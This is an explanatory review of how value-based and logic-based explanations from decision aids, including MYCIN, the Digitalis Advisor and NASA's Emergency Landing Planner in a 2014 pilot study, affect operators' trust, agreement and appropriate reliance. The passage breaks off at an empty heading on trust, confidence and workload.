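# Value-based and logic-based explanations of decision-support recommendations, and how they affect operators

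## The two explanation formats and how reliance is measured

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends an option, or ranks several, for a person (the operator) who makes the final choice. Such aids suggest runways to pilots, vehicles to mission controllers and doses to doctors. The operator is responsible for the decision and has to judge each time whether to follow the advice, so designers often show an explanation beside the recommendation. Dao et al. (2015) argue for doing this in aviation because pilots remain responsible for the flight and must understand the basis of the options on the screen before they choose among them.

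A value-based explanation shows the quantities behind a ranking, either an overall score or probability, or the factor scores and weights that produce it. A logic-based explanation states, in words or rules, the reasons or steps that lead from the facts to the recommendation. For example, suppose a flight cannot land at its destination and the aid recommends a runway at another airport. A value-based explanation could be that the crew has a 55% chance of landing there at the first attempt, and a logic-based explanation could be that the crosswind on that runway is near the limit.

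The contrast comes from experiments in which NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory asked airline pilots to choose diversion airports. The 55% figure appears in the sample screen of a 2016 simulation by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, described in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. The crosswind remark is a milder version of an example in Ho, Koltai and Johnson's *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (2014), where the aid rated a runway "Unacceptable" because the crosswind was too high for a safe landing. In both experiments the "Logic" screen added reasons to the percentage, so the pilots never saw reasons alone.

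### What a number leaves out, and what a reason leaves out

A 55% chance of success leaves a 45% chance of a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the approach and tries again. Lyons, Sadler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* that this does not mean a 45% chance of crashing.

In the 2014 study, the number came from NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, a program that estimates risk separately for the route (distance, turns, weather and terrain), the approach (cloud ceiling, visibility and weather) and the runway (length, width, surface, landing speed and wind). The planner computes a percentage for each factor and each segment, then combines them, with their interactions, into the overall figure. A pilot who sees only that figure can quickly compare two runways, but she cannot tell whether the risk comes from a thunderstorm on the route or a short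 runway. She therefore cannot judge whether information she has but the planner lacks would change the answer.

A reason such as "crosswind near the limit" gives the pilot something to check against the airport's weather broadcast, but it doesn't show how much the crosswind should count against a longer flight to somewhere calmer. A single reason can also mislead when factors interact. According to the training manual that Ho and colleagues gave their pilots, bad weather alone would not make an approach unacceptable, but bad weather together with poor visibility would.

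The two formats overlap. A value-based explanation may give one overall score, or the score and weight of every factor. In an experiment by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles. The display showed bars for each vehicle's travel time, discoverability and fuel consumption, along with weights such as 20%, 40% and 40%. A reader can infer from this display that one vehicle is better because it is harder to discover and discoverability counts twice as much as travel time, which is the argument a logic-based explanation would state in words.

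Logic-based explanations vary just as much, from a short list of reasons to a full chain of steps, and some are numbers expressed as words. On the scale that Ho and colleagues used, for example, "Unacceptable" meant 40% or below, and 55% would have counted as "Poor". The content of a display therefore matters more than the label its designers gave it.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the recommendation, and neither format guarantees this. A score that the program computes, uses for ranking and then displays is faithful by construction, but a sentence composed afterwards to fit the answer may not be. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness for an aid that flags cyberattacks on drones. They replaced the values of up to five of the inputs that the explanation ranked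 as most influential with other realistic values, and measured how far the aid's probability fell.

### Understanding, trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

Understanding is knowledge of how the aid reaches its advice. In a strict test, the operator predicts what the aid will recommend in a new case or answers quiz questions about how it works. Nguyen and colleagues gave a knowledge test after the task. Self-report is easier to collect but weaker. Ho and colleagues asked pilots to rate how well they understood why the planner had offered particular diversions, and a pilot can give a high rating and be mistaken. Gegoff and colleagues built a test into the task by having participants judge on every trial whether the aid's information was accurate, as well as whether to take its advice.

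Trust is the operator's stated willingness to depend on the aid. In the 2016 simulation, pilots rated seven statements on a seven-point scale, including one that they would feel comfortable relying on the aid's recommendations in the future. They gave these ratings once after each explanation condition, so the score cannot show which recommendations they were wary of or whether their wariness was justified.

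Reliance is what operators do with the advice, regardless of how much they say they trust it, and software can log it. Sadler and colleagues recorded whether each pilot sent the aircraft to the recommended runway and whether the pilot had opened the weather broadcast or approach charts that the recommendation was based on. The second record measures verification, which is checking the data before acting on advice.

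Agreement is the share of recommendations, right or wrong, that the operator follows. When operators rate or rank options instead of choosing one, agreement needs a different statistic. Ho and colleagues compared the pilots' safety ratings with the planner's using kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance. They compared the two preference rankings using rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

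None of this shows whether the operator should have agreed. Appropriate reliance means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Much of the human-factors literature calls these misuse and disuse. To measure both, an experimenter has to include some wrong recommendations and know which ones they are. If all the advice is right, the agreement rate only measures how often people accept right advice, and over-reliance cannot be observed.

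### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. A study needs both rates, as an invented example shows. An aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 70 |
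| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 16 | 6 |
| Agreement | 92% | 76% |
| Hit rate | 95% | 87.5% |
| Correct rejection rate | 20% | 70% |
| Advice used correctly | 80% | 84% |

Operator A agrees with the aid far more often than operator B but uses it less well. A's 80 correct uses consist of 76 hits and 4 rejections of wrong advice, the same total as someone who accepts every recommendation. B has six fewer hits but ten more correct rejections, for a total of 84 correct uses. A study that reported only agreement would make A appear to use the aid better.

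The last row follows from the two rates above it. If *r* is the share of recommendations that are right, then

correct use = *r* × hit rate + (1 − *r*) × correct rejection rate.

A percentage point of hit rate adds four times as much to overall decision accuracy as a point of correct rejection rate when *r* = 0.8, and nineteen times as much when *r* = 0.95. With a very reliable aid, overall accuracy therefore depends little on whether the operator catches errors.

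The sum also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A rejects 4 right recommendations and accepts 16 wrong ones, while B rejects 10 right ones and accepts 6 wrong ones. A's record is better only if rejecting a right recommendation is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as accepting a wrong one.

There are two reasons to be careful when comparing such figures across studies. First, someone who rejects bad advice may still choose badly. The vehicle experiment had only two plans, so anyone who rejected a wrong Plan A automatically got the right answer, but a pilot with several runways left can reject a poor one and pick a worse one. Second, studies define their measures differently. Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only if the participant also correctly judged whether the aid's information was accurate, which can lower the hit rate but not raise it.

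### First and final answers

Some experiments ask participants for an answer both before and after they see the advice, to show who changed their mind. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the aid's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their original answer.

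Suppose an operator reviews 20 alerts, and the aid is right on 14 of them. She starts out wrong on five of those 14 and switches to the aid's answer on three, so her relative AI reliance is 3/5, or 0.6. The aid is wrong on the other six alerts. She starts out right on four of those and keeps her answer on one, so her relative self-reliance is 1/4, or 0.25. If her other answers don't change, she gains three right answers by switching to the aid's answer and loses three, so her final score is the same as her initial score.

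Nguyen and colleagues used this split of 14 right and six wrong verdicts with 57 participants. Participants who saw a dashboard of explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw the verdict alone (0.50 against 0.35) and much lower relative self-reliance (0.29 against 0.57). Their accuracy still rose, from 0.62 to 0.74, which is possible because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones. The self-reliance figures are noisy, with standard deviations of about 0.45, and each person's value is based on at most six alerts. Both measures also leave out cases where the person and the aid are both wrong at first, and where an explanation might do harm by confirming the mistake.

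### Calibrated trust

Most of this work takes its account of how trust relates to reliance from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the automation shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an aid but not use it because using it takes too long, or because she is even more confident in her own judgement. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a log of choices as a measure of reliance.

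Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers. Lee and See also describe the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

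In the 100-recommendation example, correct reliance depends mostly on specificity. An operator who knows that the aid is right 80% of the time, and so accepts 80 recommendations at random, can expect to accept 64 correct ones and reject 4 incorrect ones. That makes 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if she accepted everything. Knowing the aid's average accuracy doesn't help her unless she can also tell good recommendations from bad ones, and an explanation improves reliance only to the extent that it helps her do so.

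Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which trust can rest: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it). Logic-based explanations and displays of factor scores and weights are process information. The overall probability is harder to classify. It resembles performance information, but the 55% is the chance of a successful landing, not a measure of the aid's reliability. The aid may be correct that the best available runway offers only a 55% chance, so a pilot who reads the low figure as a sign of a poor recommendation is confusing the risk of the landing with the quality of the advice.

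### The levels of agent transparency

Human-factors researchers mostly discuss explanations under the term "transparency", which means how much an aid shows of its aims, reasoning and expected results. They commonly use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues. The model draws on Mica Endsley's theory that people become aware of a situation by perceiving its elements, understanding them together, and projecting what will happen next. In a summary of the model by Chen, Barnes and colleagues, Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning process, and Level 3 its projection of future outcomes.

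Sadler and colleagues placed their reasoning statements at Level 2 of the model and their display of the probability of a successful landing at Level 3. A logic-based explanation therefore belongs to Level 2. A value-based explanation can belong to either level, since Gegoff and colleagues treat their display of weights and factor scores as reasoning and put it at Level 2.

Designs also do not have to add the levels in order. Sadler and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, and that reading the reasons could delay the decision. The NASA screens added the Level 3 number before the Level 2 reasons, whereas experiments with uninhabited vehicles have typically added reasoning first and then projections. "High transparency" therefore means different things in the two lines of work, and a finding that more transparency helped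 is not by itself evidence that either numbers or reasons work better.

The findings vary. Chen and colleagues report that task performance improved consistently across their own simulations as the agents became more transparent. Gegoff and colleagues, looking at a wider set of studies, found that people typically used more transparent aids more accurately. They also found that some experiments showed no benefit, and that in at least one, people used the aid less accurately because they tended to agree with it.

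## Rule traces and weighted scores in early advisory programs

Both explanation formats predate the research on transparency. They come from advisory programs of the 1970s and 1980s, many of them medical, and each format followed from how the program computed its advice. A program that chained if-then rules could print the rules it had used, and one that added up weighted scores could display the scores.

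### Replaying the rules in MYCIN

MYCIN, a 1970s program from Stanford University, advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules acquired from specialists. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), then it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of 0.8. The certainty factor measures how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the rule's conditions definitely hold.

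Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN turned such rules into explanations. The program works backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism, and tests the conditions of the rules that could determine it. If a condition depends on a fact the program lacks, finding that fact becomes a subgoal, and the program either tries further rules or asks the doctor. As it works, it builds a history tree that records each goal, the rules it tried and why any rule failed.

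The explanations come from this tree. At any question, the doctor can type WHY to see the goal one level up and the rule that connects it to the question. Typing HOW traces down the tree, from a fact to the rules or answers that established it.

In the example from Scott and colleagues, the program's fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. When the doctor typed WHY, the program displayed its goal, which was to find the organism's category, and Rule 037. Three of the rule's four conditions already held, because the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also came from outside the hospital, the program would conclude with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moved up to Rule 003, which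 uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor then typed HOW to see the basis for "facultative", and the program cited Rule 027. For the gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question she had answered.

Nobody had to write these replies in advance because the programmers composed every rule from 60 building blocks, each with an English template. The program could therefore translate a new rule into English as soon as someone added it. The trace was also guaranteed to be faithful because it consisted of the rules that had run.

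The trace could still give a wrong impression. The reply to the first WHY listed "facultative" as already established. Only the reply to HOW showed that Rule 027 supported "facultative" at 0.8 and "anaerobic" at 0.2. A doctor who didn't ask HOW would mistake a probable finding for a firm one and also overrate Rule 037, since its 0.8 assumes that all four conditions are certain. But the trace did name a specific finding that she could check with the laboratory.

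### Why a rule fired and why it is sound

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey reports that MYCIN's explanations were of surprisingly little use to medical students when he tried to teach them with its rules, using a tutoring program named GUIDON. MYCIN interpreted WHY only as a request for the rule in which the current goal appears and the goal that rule serves. It had no answer for a student who wanted to know why the rule was true.

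One MYCIN rule bars tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight because the drug deposits in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN's developers left out this reason, which the program didn't need to apply the rule correctly. But a doctor deciding whether to accept the advice needs to know the reason so she can weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat. With only the rule trace, she can confirm that the child is seven but can't tell whether this case justifies breaking the rule.

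Clancey's longer example is a rule for bacterial meningitis in a patient who is taking corticosteroids. When the evidence is only circumstantial, the rule assigns 0.4 to *E. coli* and 0.2 to *Klebsiella*. The medical rationale is that steroids weaken the immune response, which exposes the patient to bacteria that normally live in the body. Other rules need less support. The rule that a male patient is not pregnant needs hardly any, and some rules follow from definitions. Causal rules are harder to justify, and Clancey found that doctors who believed and followed them often couldn't explain why they were correct.

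A trace also leaves out the program's strategy, which is its plan for the order in which to consider hypotheses. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, because the rule's author had put the conditions in that order, but the program did not store the reasons for the order. MYCIN tried rules for the same goal in order of rule number, so it often considered a hypothesis first because someone had entered that rule first.

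According to Clancey, the numbers in causal rules, called certainty factors, generally combined probability with costs and benefits, because they also reflected how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A doctor would therefore be wrong to read 0.4 for *E. coli* as a 40% chance.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, makes much the same criticism based on a different program, MIT's Digitalis Advisor. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, some were confused by the wording of its questions, and some wanted a justification. For example, one user asked why the program called for a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout answered that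 the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Translating the code into English could answer the questions about calculation but not this one. The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyze them, so they show that users ask such questions but not how often.

Swartout compared an expert system to a cook who follows a cake recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The cake comes out well, but the cook cannot say which steps matter. To address this, he had a second program write the advisor and record its reasons as it went. The second program drew on a domain model of textbook facts and a set of methods called domain principles. The model might contain the fact that low blood potassium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can cause. A principle might be to lower a drug's dose when the patient has a condition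 that adds to its toxic effect. The second program combined the two into a step that checks potassium and lowers the digitalis dose if potassium is low, and the record of that combination became the justification for the step.

This approach also made the justification faithful. Canned text, which a programmer writes beforehand and stores beside the code, can become inaccurate if someone later changes the code without updating the text. Swartout rebuilt major portions of the Digitalis Advisor using the more faithful approach and judged the explanations superior. The drawback is that somebody has to write out the textbook knowledge, which the advisor does not need in order to give good advice.

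### Splitting a weighted sum into contributions

A simple form of value-based advice gives each option a score on each factor, multiplies the score by the factor's weight and adds up the results:

V(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is option *a*'s score on factor *i*, and wᵢ is that factor's weight. The program recommends the option with the highest total. Morton's *Multiattribute value elicitation* presents this weighted sum as the typical form of multiattribute value theory and stresses that it assumes preferential independence. Roughly, the trade-off a person will accept between two factors must not depend on the levels of the others. Weather and visibility in NASA's landing planner violate this assumption, because how much extra distance a pilot would fly to avoid bad weather depends on how well she could see through it.

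When the assumption holds, the formula comes with its own explanation. The gap between options *a* and *b* splits into one piece per factor:

V(a) − V(b) = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b))

Each piece is the factor's contribution to *a*'s score minus its contribution to *b*'s, so it is positive when the factor favours *a* and negative when it favours *b*. The pieces add up exactly to the lead, so displaying all of them shows everything that entered the comparison.

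In *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, Klein (1987) proposed building explanations on decision-theoretic models. He distinguished explicit models of choice, which represent the factors behind a choice, from implicit ones, such as a fixed order of options coded by a programmer. A program can display the justification for a choice, and the user can dispute it, when the model is explicit; otherwise the justification stays in the programmer's mind.

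Klein and Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, later developed the idea into Interpretive Value Analysis, published in 1994. *User Explanation*, part of a PUC-Rio thesis, summarises its two main concepts. Compellingness is the weighted difference between two options on one objective, the same as the contribution difference above. An objective is "notably compelling" if its compellingness passes a threshold set in standard deviations. This test lets a program pick out the few factors worth mentioning when a model has dozens.

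Klein (2013), in *Decision-Analytic Intelligent Systems*, describes a working version named VIRTUS. In the book's example, a computer-operations manager has a large file stuck in the queue for a broken printer and eight ways to clear it from the queue. VIRTUS recommends moving the file to its owner's disk storage for later printing. On request, it lists the consequences, including an extra cost of 50 cents and 32.1 minutes of extra delay for the owner. If the manager is unconvinced, he can ask for more explanation or correct the part of the model that looks wrong, and VIRTUS computes the choice again. Klein compiled a vocabulary of more than 100 terms for phrasing the system's replies, based partly on recorded conversations about choices.

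Interpretive Value Analysis covers choices whose outcomes are certain. The outcome of a diversion is uncertain because the landing may fail, so a program advising on one has to compare expected utilities, which weight each outcome's value by its probability. *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (1988) describes how to explain those comparisons to clinicians. The program works out symbolically why one option has the higher expected utility, then writes the argument in English without formulas, probabilities or utilities. The explanation is logic-based even though the calculation is value-based, so the way a program computes its advice does not determine which format the user sees.

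### One recommendation in both formats

An invented case shows what each format leaves out. An airline passenger is seriously ill, and the aid compares two airports on landing safety, distance and medical care. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher distance score means a shorter flight.

| Factor | Weight | Airport A | Airport B | Contribution difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing safety | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.05 |
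| Distance | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.06 |
| Medical care | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.15 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.75 | +0.04 |

From the totals alone, the crew would learn only that A is slightly better. The last column shows that B is both safer to land at and closer, and that A leads only because of medical care, so the crew knows to check that score and its weight. B would come out ahead if the hospital near A deserved a score of 0.76 instead of 0.9, or if medical care counted for less than about 0.24 and the other two weights kept their proportions. This sensitivity to the weights is one reason to let operators change them, as NASA later did with dispatchers.

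A program that mentioned only notably compelling factors would give a much shorter explanation. Suppose its threshold is one standard deviation above the average size of the three differences, or about 0.13. Only medical care exceeds it, so the crew would read that A has better medical care but nothing about B's safer runway. The explanation is true and identifies the deciding factor, but it omits both considerations a captain might use to overrule the aid.

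Now suppose that the aid reaches the same advice with three rules:

1. If an airport's landing-safety score is at least 0.7, landing there is acceptable.
2. If its medical-care score is at least 0.7, the local hospital can treat the passenger.
3. If landing is acceptable and the hospital can treat the passenger, recommend the airport.

A trace of this chain would read, "Landing at A is acceptable, and the hospital near A can treat the passenger, so divert to A." The crew can understand this immediately and confirm the medical part by radio. But the trace doesn't show that B is safer and nearer, or that the choice was close. It also leaves out the reason for setting the limit at 0.7, the same kind of omission Clancey criticized in MYCIN's rules.

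The crew also can't tell from the table why medical care should count for 0.3, or whether a score of 0.9 means a heart unit next to the airport or a large general hospital an hour away. In a weighted sum, a strong score on one factor can also make up for a terrible one on another. With these weights, an airport that scored 0.1 for landing safety and 1.0 for everything else would total 0.55 and rank above an airport with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which would total 0.54. The first rule in the chain would reject the airport with the dangerous runway.

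The two versions agree here only because of the particular scores. If A's landing-safety score fell to 0.71, its weighted total would be 0.745 and the sum would favour B, while the rules would still recommend A. If a designer used the weighted sum to choose the airport but displayed the rules because crews find them easier to read, the explanation would not be faithful to how the choice was made, and the crew could not notice this until the two methods recommended different airports.

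### How common traces became

*A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support and Recommender Systems* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covers 217 studies, selected from 1,209 papers found in a search of four databases in August 2016. It reports that classical expert systems most often explained themselves with information about the inference process, such as traces. Of the approaches reviewed, 37 could answer "Why is the system asking for this?", 13 could answer "why not?" and 10 could answer "what if?".

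Nunes and Jannach counted 142 studies in which the program reasoned from encoded knowledge. Of these, 79 used rules and only nine used multi-criteria decision making, the family of methods that includes the weighted sum. The number of rule-based studies rose from 28 in the 1980s to 33 in the 1990s, then fell to 11 in the 2000s and seven after 2010. Multi-criteria studies went from none in the 1980s to five after 2010. These counts are only indirect evidence of how the programs explained their recommendations, although Nunes and Jannach found that in most cases the explanation closely followed the reasoning method.

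The popularity of rule traces is little evidence of whether they helped anyone. Nunes and Jannach note that people without expertise often found the chains of rules hard to follow, and that many chains served only for debugging. None of the 1980s studies that proposed an explanation technique or tool evaluated it beyond a toy example, and only eight of the 1990s studies did, about 13%.

### Traces, strategies and justifications in front of auditors

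*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports an early laboratory experiment in which twenty practising auditors evaluated an expert system's outputs. The experiment compared three types of explanation: a trace of the rules, an account of the overall problem-solving strategy, and a justification, which gives the causal argument or rationale behind an inference. The trace is close to what MYCIN could print, and the other two are close to the things Clancey found missing from it.

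Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes toward the system the most. This fits Clancey and Swartout's argument, based on their own programs, that experienced people want to know why a step is reasonable. All three types of explanation give reasons in words but did not work equally well, which is a reason not to treat logic-based explanations as a single category. With only 20 participants, the ranking of the types is less certain than the general finding that explanations can increase acceptance.

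Acceptance is an attitude toward advice, closer to trust or agreement than to appropriate reliance. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to carry over to fields like auditing, where decisions are consequential and hard to verify. The difficulty of verification also makes it hard to tell whether the extra acceptance was deserved. A good causal argument might help an auditor recognise sound advice, or it might make any advice sound better, and acceptance could rise in either case. Accuracy could also rise in either case if the aid is usually right, because people would score better just by accepting more of its advice.

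Nunes and Jannach list another comparison of the same three types, in which traces did better than justifications and strategy explanations on effectiveness and usefulness, with no difference in satisfaction. They define effectiveness as helping users judge whether a recommendation is right for them. This is closer to appropriate reliance than persuasion is, so the most persuasive type of explanation may not be the one that best helps users judge a recommendation.

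Arnold, Herbert and colleagues note in *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations* that expertise affects which explanations users choose to look at. They also criticise earlier studies for relying on simulated systems that generally offered explanations only after the recommendation. Experiments designed this way cannot measure the benefit of explanations given earlier. A doctor using MYCIN, for example, could type WHY during a consultation, before receiving any advice, and catch a mistaken assumption in time to correct it.

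## Pilots ranking emergency airports: the 2014 NASA study

NASA built its Emergency Landing Planner for damaged aircraft. *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009) begins with United flight 232, which lost all its flight controls in 1989 when debris from a failed engine cut the hydraulic lines. The crew steered to Sioux City, Iowa, using engine thrust. The aircraft broke up on landing, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. Engineers have since developed control systems that help pilots keep a damaged aircraft flying, but pilots must still decide where to land. The planner searches for a low-risk path to each runway within range and lists the options from safest to riskiest.

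### How the planner arrives at a percentage

The planner multiplies probabilities of success, whereas a weighted sum adds up scores. In the 2009 prototype, the chance of getting safely through one leg of the route in bad weather is

P(leg) = (c × 0.9ˢ)ᴰ

Here D is the length of the leg in nautical miles, c is the chance of keeping control over one mile in calm air, and s is the severity of the weather, from 1 (light) to 5 (extreme). For an undamaged airliner c is close to 1, so the chance of keeping control in extreme weather is about 0.59 over one mile and 0.21 over three. Meuleau and colleagues thought this might be too low but kept it for the time being because it steered the planner away from storms. Other factors lower the result for every turn and for the risk that the damage worsens on a long flight.

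On the approach, cloud ceiling and visibility each supply a factor between 0 and 1:

ceiling factor = (ceiling − decision altitude) / 1000

visibility factor = (visibility − 0.5) / 2.5

Heights are in feet and visibility is in miles. Decision altitude is the height at which the crew must see the runway or break off the approach. The ceiling factor reaches 1 when the cloud base is at least 1,000 feet above that height, and the visibility factor reaches 1 at three miles. The planner requires about 40 feet of runway for each knot of touchdown speed. A shorter runway reduces the chance of success in proportion, but a longer one doesn't increase it. Width, landing speed and crosswind have their own factors.

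If the ceiling is 800 feet, the decision altitude is 200 feet, the visibility is two miles and nothing else is wrong, both approach factors are 0.6. Either problem alone would leave a 60% chance of success, but together they leave 36%. The pilots' training manual described this kind of interaction. Multiplication also prevents a good runway from making up for very low visibility, as it could in a weighted sum. Once visibility drops below half a mile, its factor is zero, so the product is zero however good the runway is.

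Meuleau and colleagues then multiplied the chance of failure by the number of people at risk, so the prototype ranked its options by expected deaths. They called this a rough way to rank options and did not intend to show pilots the numbers. In the 2014 study, Ho and colleagues did show pilots a number, but it was the chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. A figure such as 34% looks far more exact than the rough estimates the planner started from.

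The percentage also may not fully explain the planner's ranking. The training manual lists population density among the planner's inputs. Density affects how many people on the ground a crash might kill, but it can't affect the pilot's chance of landing. If density influenced the ranking, the percentage left out part of the basis for the recommendation.

### The long runway at Colorado Springs

The case for showing pilots more information came from an earlier simulator trial, described by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues in *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*. In 2010, five crews of airline pilots each spent two days in a full-motion simulator, flying damaged aircraft and choosing where to land. On each run the crew had one of three aids: a list of nearby airports grouped by runway length, a risk-based ranking that ignored weather along the route, or the full planner. In a few very difficult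 cases, crews with the list took more than 20 minutes to decide, compared with four or five minutes with the planner. In mild weather the planner made no measurable difference, because a large airport nearby was usually the best choice and crews found it easily.

Many pilots preferred a long runway in bad weather to a shorter one in good weather. Several crews chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs, although the planner ranked it low because of blowing snow, one-mile visibility and a strong crosswind. Nearly all of those crews lost control and crashed. The planner's top choice had only a 7,000-foot runway but good visibility and a strong headwind, and crews that chose it generally landed safely.

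Under the 2009 formulas, 7,000 feet of dry runway is enough for a touchdown at up to 175 knots over the ground, so the extra 6,000 feet at Colorado Springs would not improve its rating. One-mile visibility gives a factor of 0.2. The pilots treated spare runway as a safety margin that could offset the weather, but the planner did not.

This evidence is only suggestive, because Meuleau and colleagues describe many of their results as anecdotal and do not say which aid the crews had when they chose Colorado Springs. One of the aids sorted airports by runway length, which may have encouraged the preference. The planner's display already gave rudimentary reasons through two-letter codes under each option, such as RL for a runway-length problem and CE for a low ceiling, but the cockpit display had no colour to show how serious each problem was.

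Ho and colleagues suggest that the crews might have chosen differently if they had known how risky these options were. That is an argument for a value-based explanation, because a crew that saw "CE" could tell that the ceiling was a problem, but not whether it was serious enough to go elsewhere.

### Three displays, each adding to the last

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with 12 airline pilots (ten captains and two first officers), all with more than 5,000 flying hours. They used PowerPoint slides with clickable buttons instead of a simulator. Each pilot worked through six diversions in the Denver area, two with each display. Each scenario began with a briefing and an alert, then showed a map and five possible runways. The aircraft could always fly normally, so the task differed from the planner's original purpose.

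For each runway, the Control display showed the airport's weather broadcast, the type of approach, the runway length, the distance and direction, and a map of the proposed path. It also showed ratings of the airport's medical, maintenance, airline, passenger and fuel facilities. The planner did not use these ratings, and the display contained no assessment from the planner.

The Value display added one sentence giving the pilot's chance of landing successfully in the current conditions, for example 34%. A colour showed which band the percentage fell into.

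| Chance of success at the first attempt | Rating | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | Excellent | Blue |
| 76–89% | Good | Green |
| 56–75% | Fair | Yellow |
| 41–55% | Poor | Orange |
| 40% or below | Unacceptable | Red |

The Logic display kept all of this and added an arrow under the percentage. Clicking the arrow opened separate ratings for the route, the approach and the runway, in the same five colours. Moving the cursor over a rating showed a short reason for it, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing on that runway.

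The Logic display therefore added both three segment ratings and sentences explaining them. The ratings are percentages converted into words, and by themselves they would count as a more detailed value-based explanation, since only the sentences give reasons. A pilot might have gained most of the benefit from learning that the approach was good and the runway unacceptable, before reading why.

The slides listed the five runways in random order on every display, although the planner normally puts the safest first. Pilots using Value or Logic could work out the planner's order by comparing percentages. Pilots using Control could not tell which runway the planner ranked safest, so if they agreed with it, they had reached the same view independently. Control was therefore a baseline in which pilots saw no recommendation at all, rather than an unexplained one.

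### What the planner did not know

Three of the six scenarios gave the pilot and the planner equal information. In the other three, the reason for the diversion created a need that the planner did not take into account.

| Flight | Reason for the diversion | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago to Denver | A microburst (a violent downdraft) closes Denver | Equal |
| Phoenix to Colorado Springs | Weather at the destination is below the landing minimums | Equal |
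| San Francisco to Eagle | A disabled aircraft closes the airport | Equal |
| Denver to San Francisco | A passenger has a medical emergency | Unequal |
| Denver to Seattle | A windshield shatters and snow has closed Denver | Unequal |
| Denver to Dallas | The cabin loses pressure and snow has closed Denver | Unequal |

In the medical scenario, the runway with the best chance of a successful landing might be near a town with no suitable hospital. To decide well, a pilot would have to weigh the slightly higher risk of landing elsewhere against the better care available there. The unequal scenarios are therefore the only ones in the study that test whether pilots depart from a recommendation that leaves out a relevant factor.

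The test was fairly easy. Pilots learned beforehand from the manual that the planner had no information about the passengers' condition or the airports' resources, the alert included the reason for diverting, and the facility ratings were on the same page as the recommendation. Pilots needed to remember the planner's limits and combine two pieces of information on the screen. It would have been much harder to notice that the planner had processed the weather wrongly. Neither the percentage nor the reasons covered hospitals or repairs, so both explanations could be accurate about the landing and still omit the most important fact.

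For each scenario, the pilot completed two tasks on paper. He first put each runway into one of the five safety categories, ignoring the reason for the diversion and the airport's facilities. He then ranked the runways from first to fifth choice, taking everything into account. The safety ratings show whether pilots accepted the planner's assessment of risk, and the rankings show whether they would have made the same choice. In an unequal scenario, a pilot could reasonably agree with the planner about risk but rank the runways differently.

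### Trust, confidence and workload

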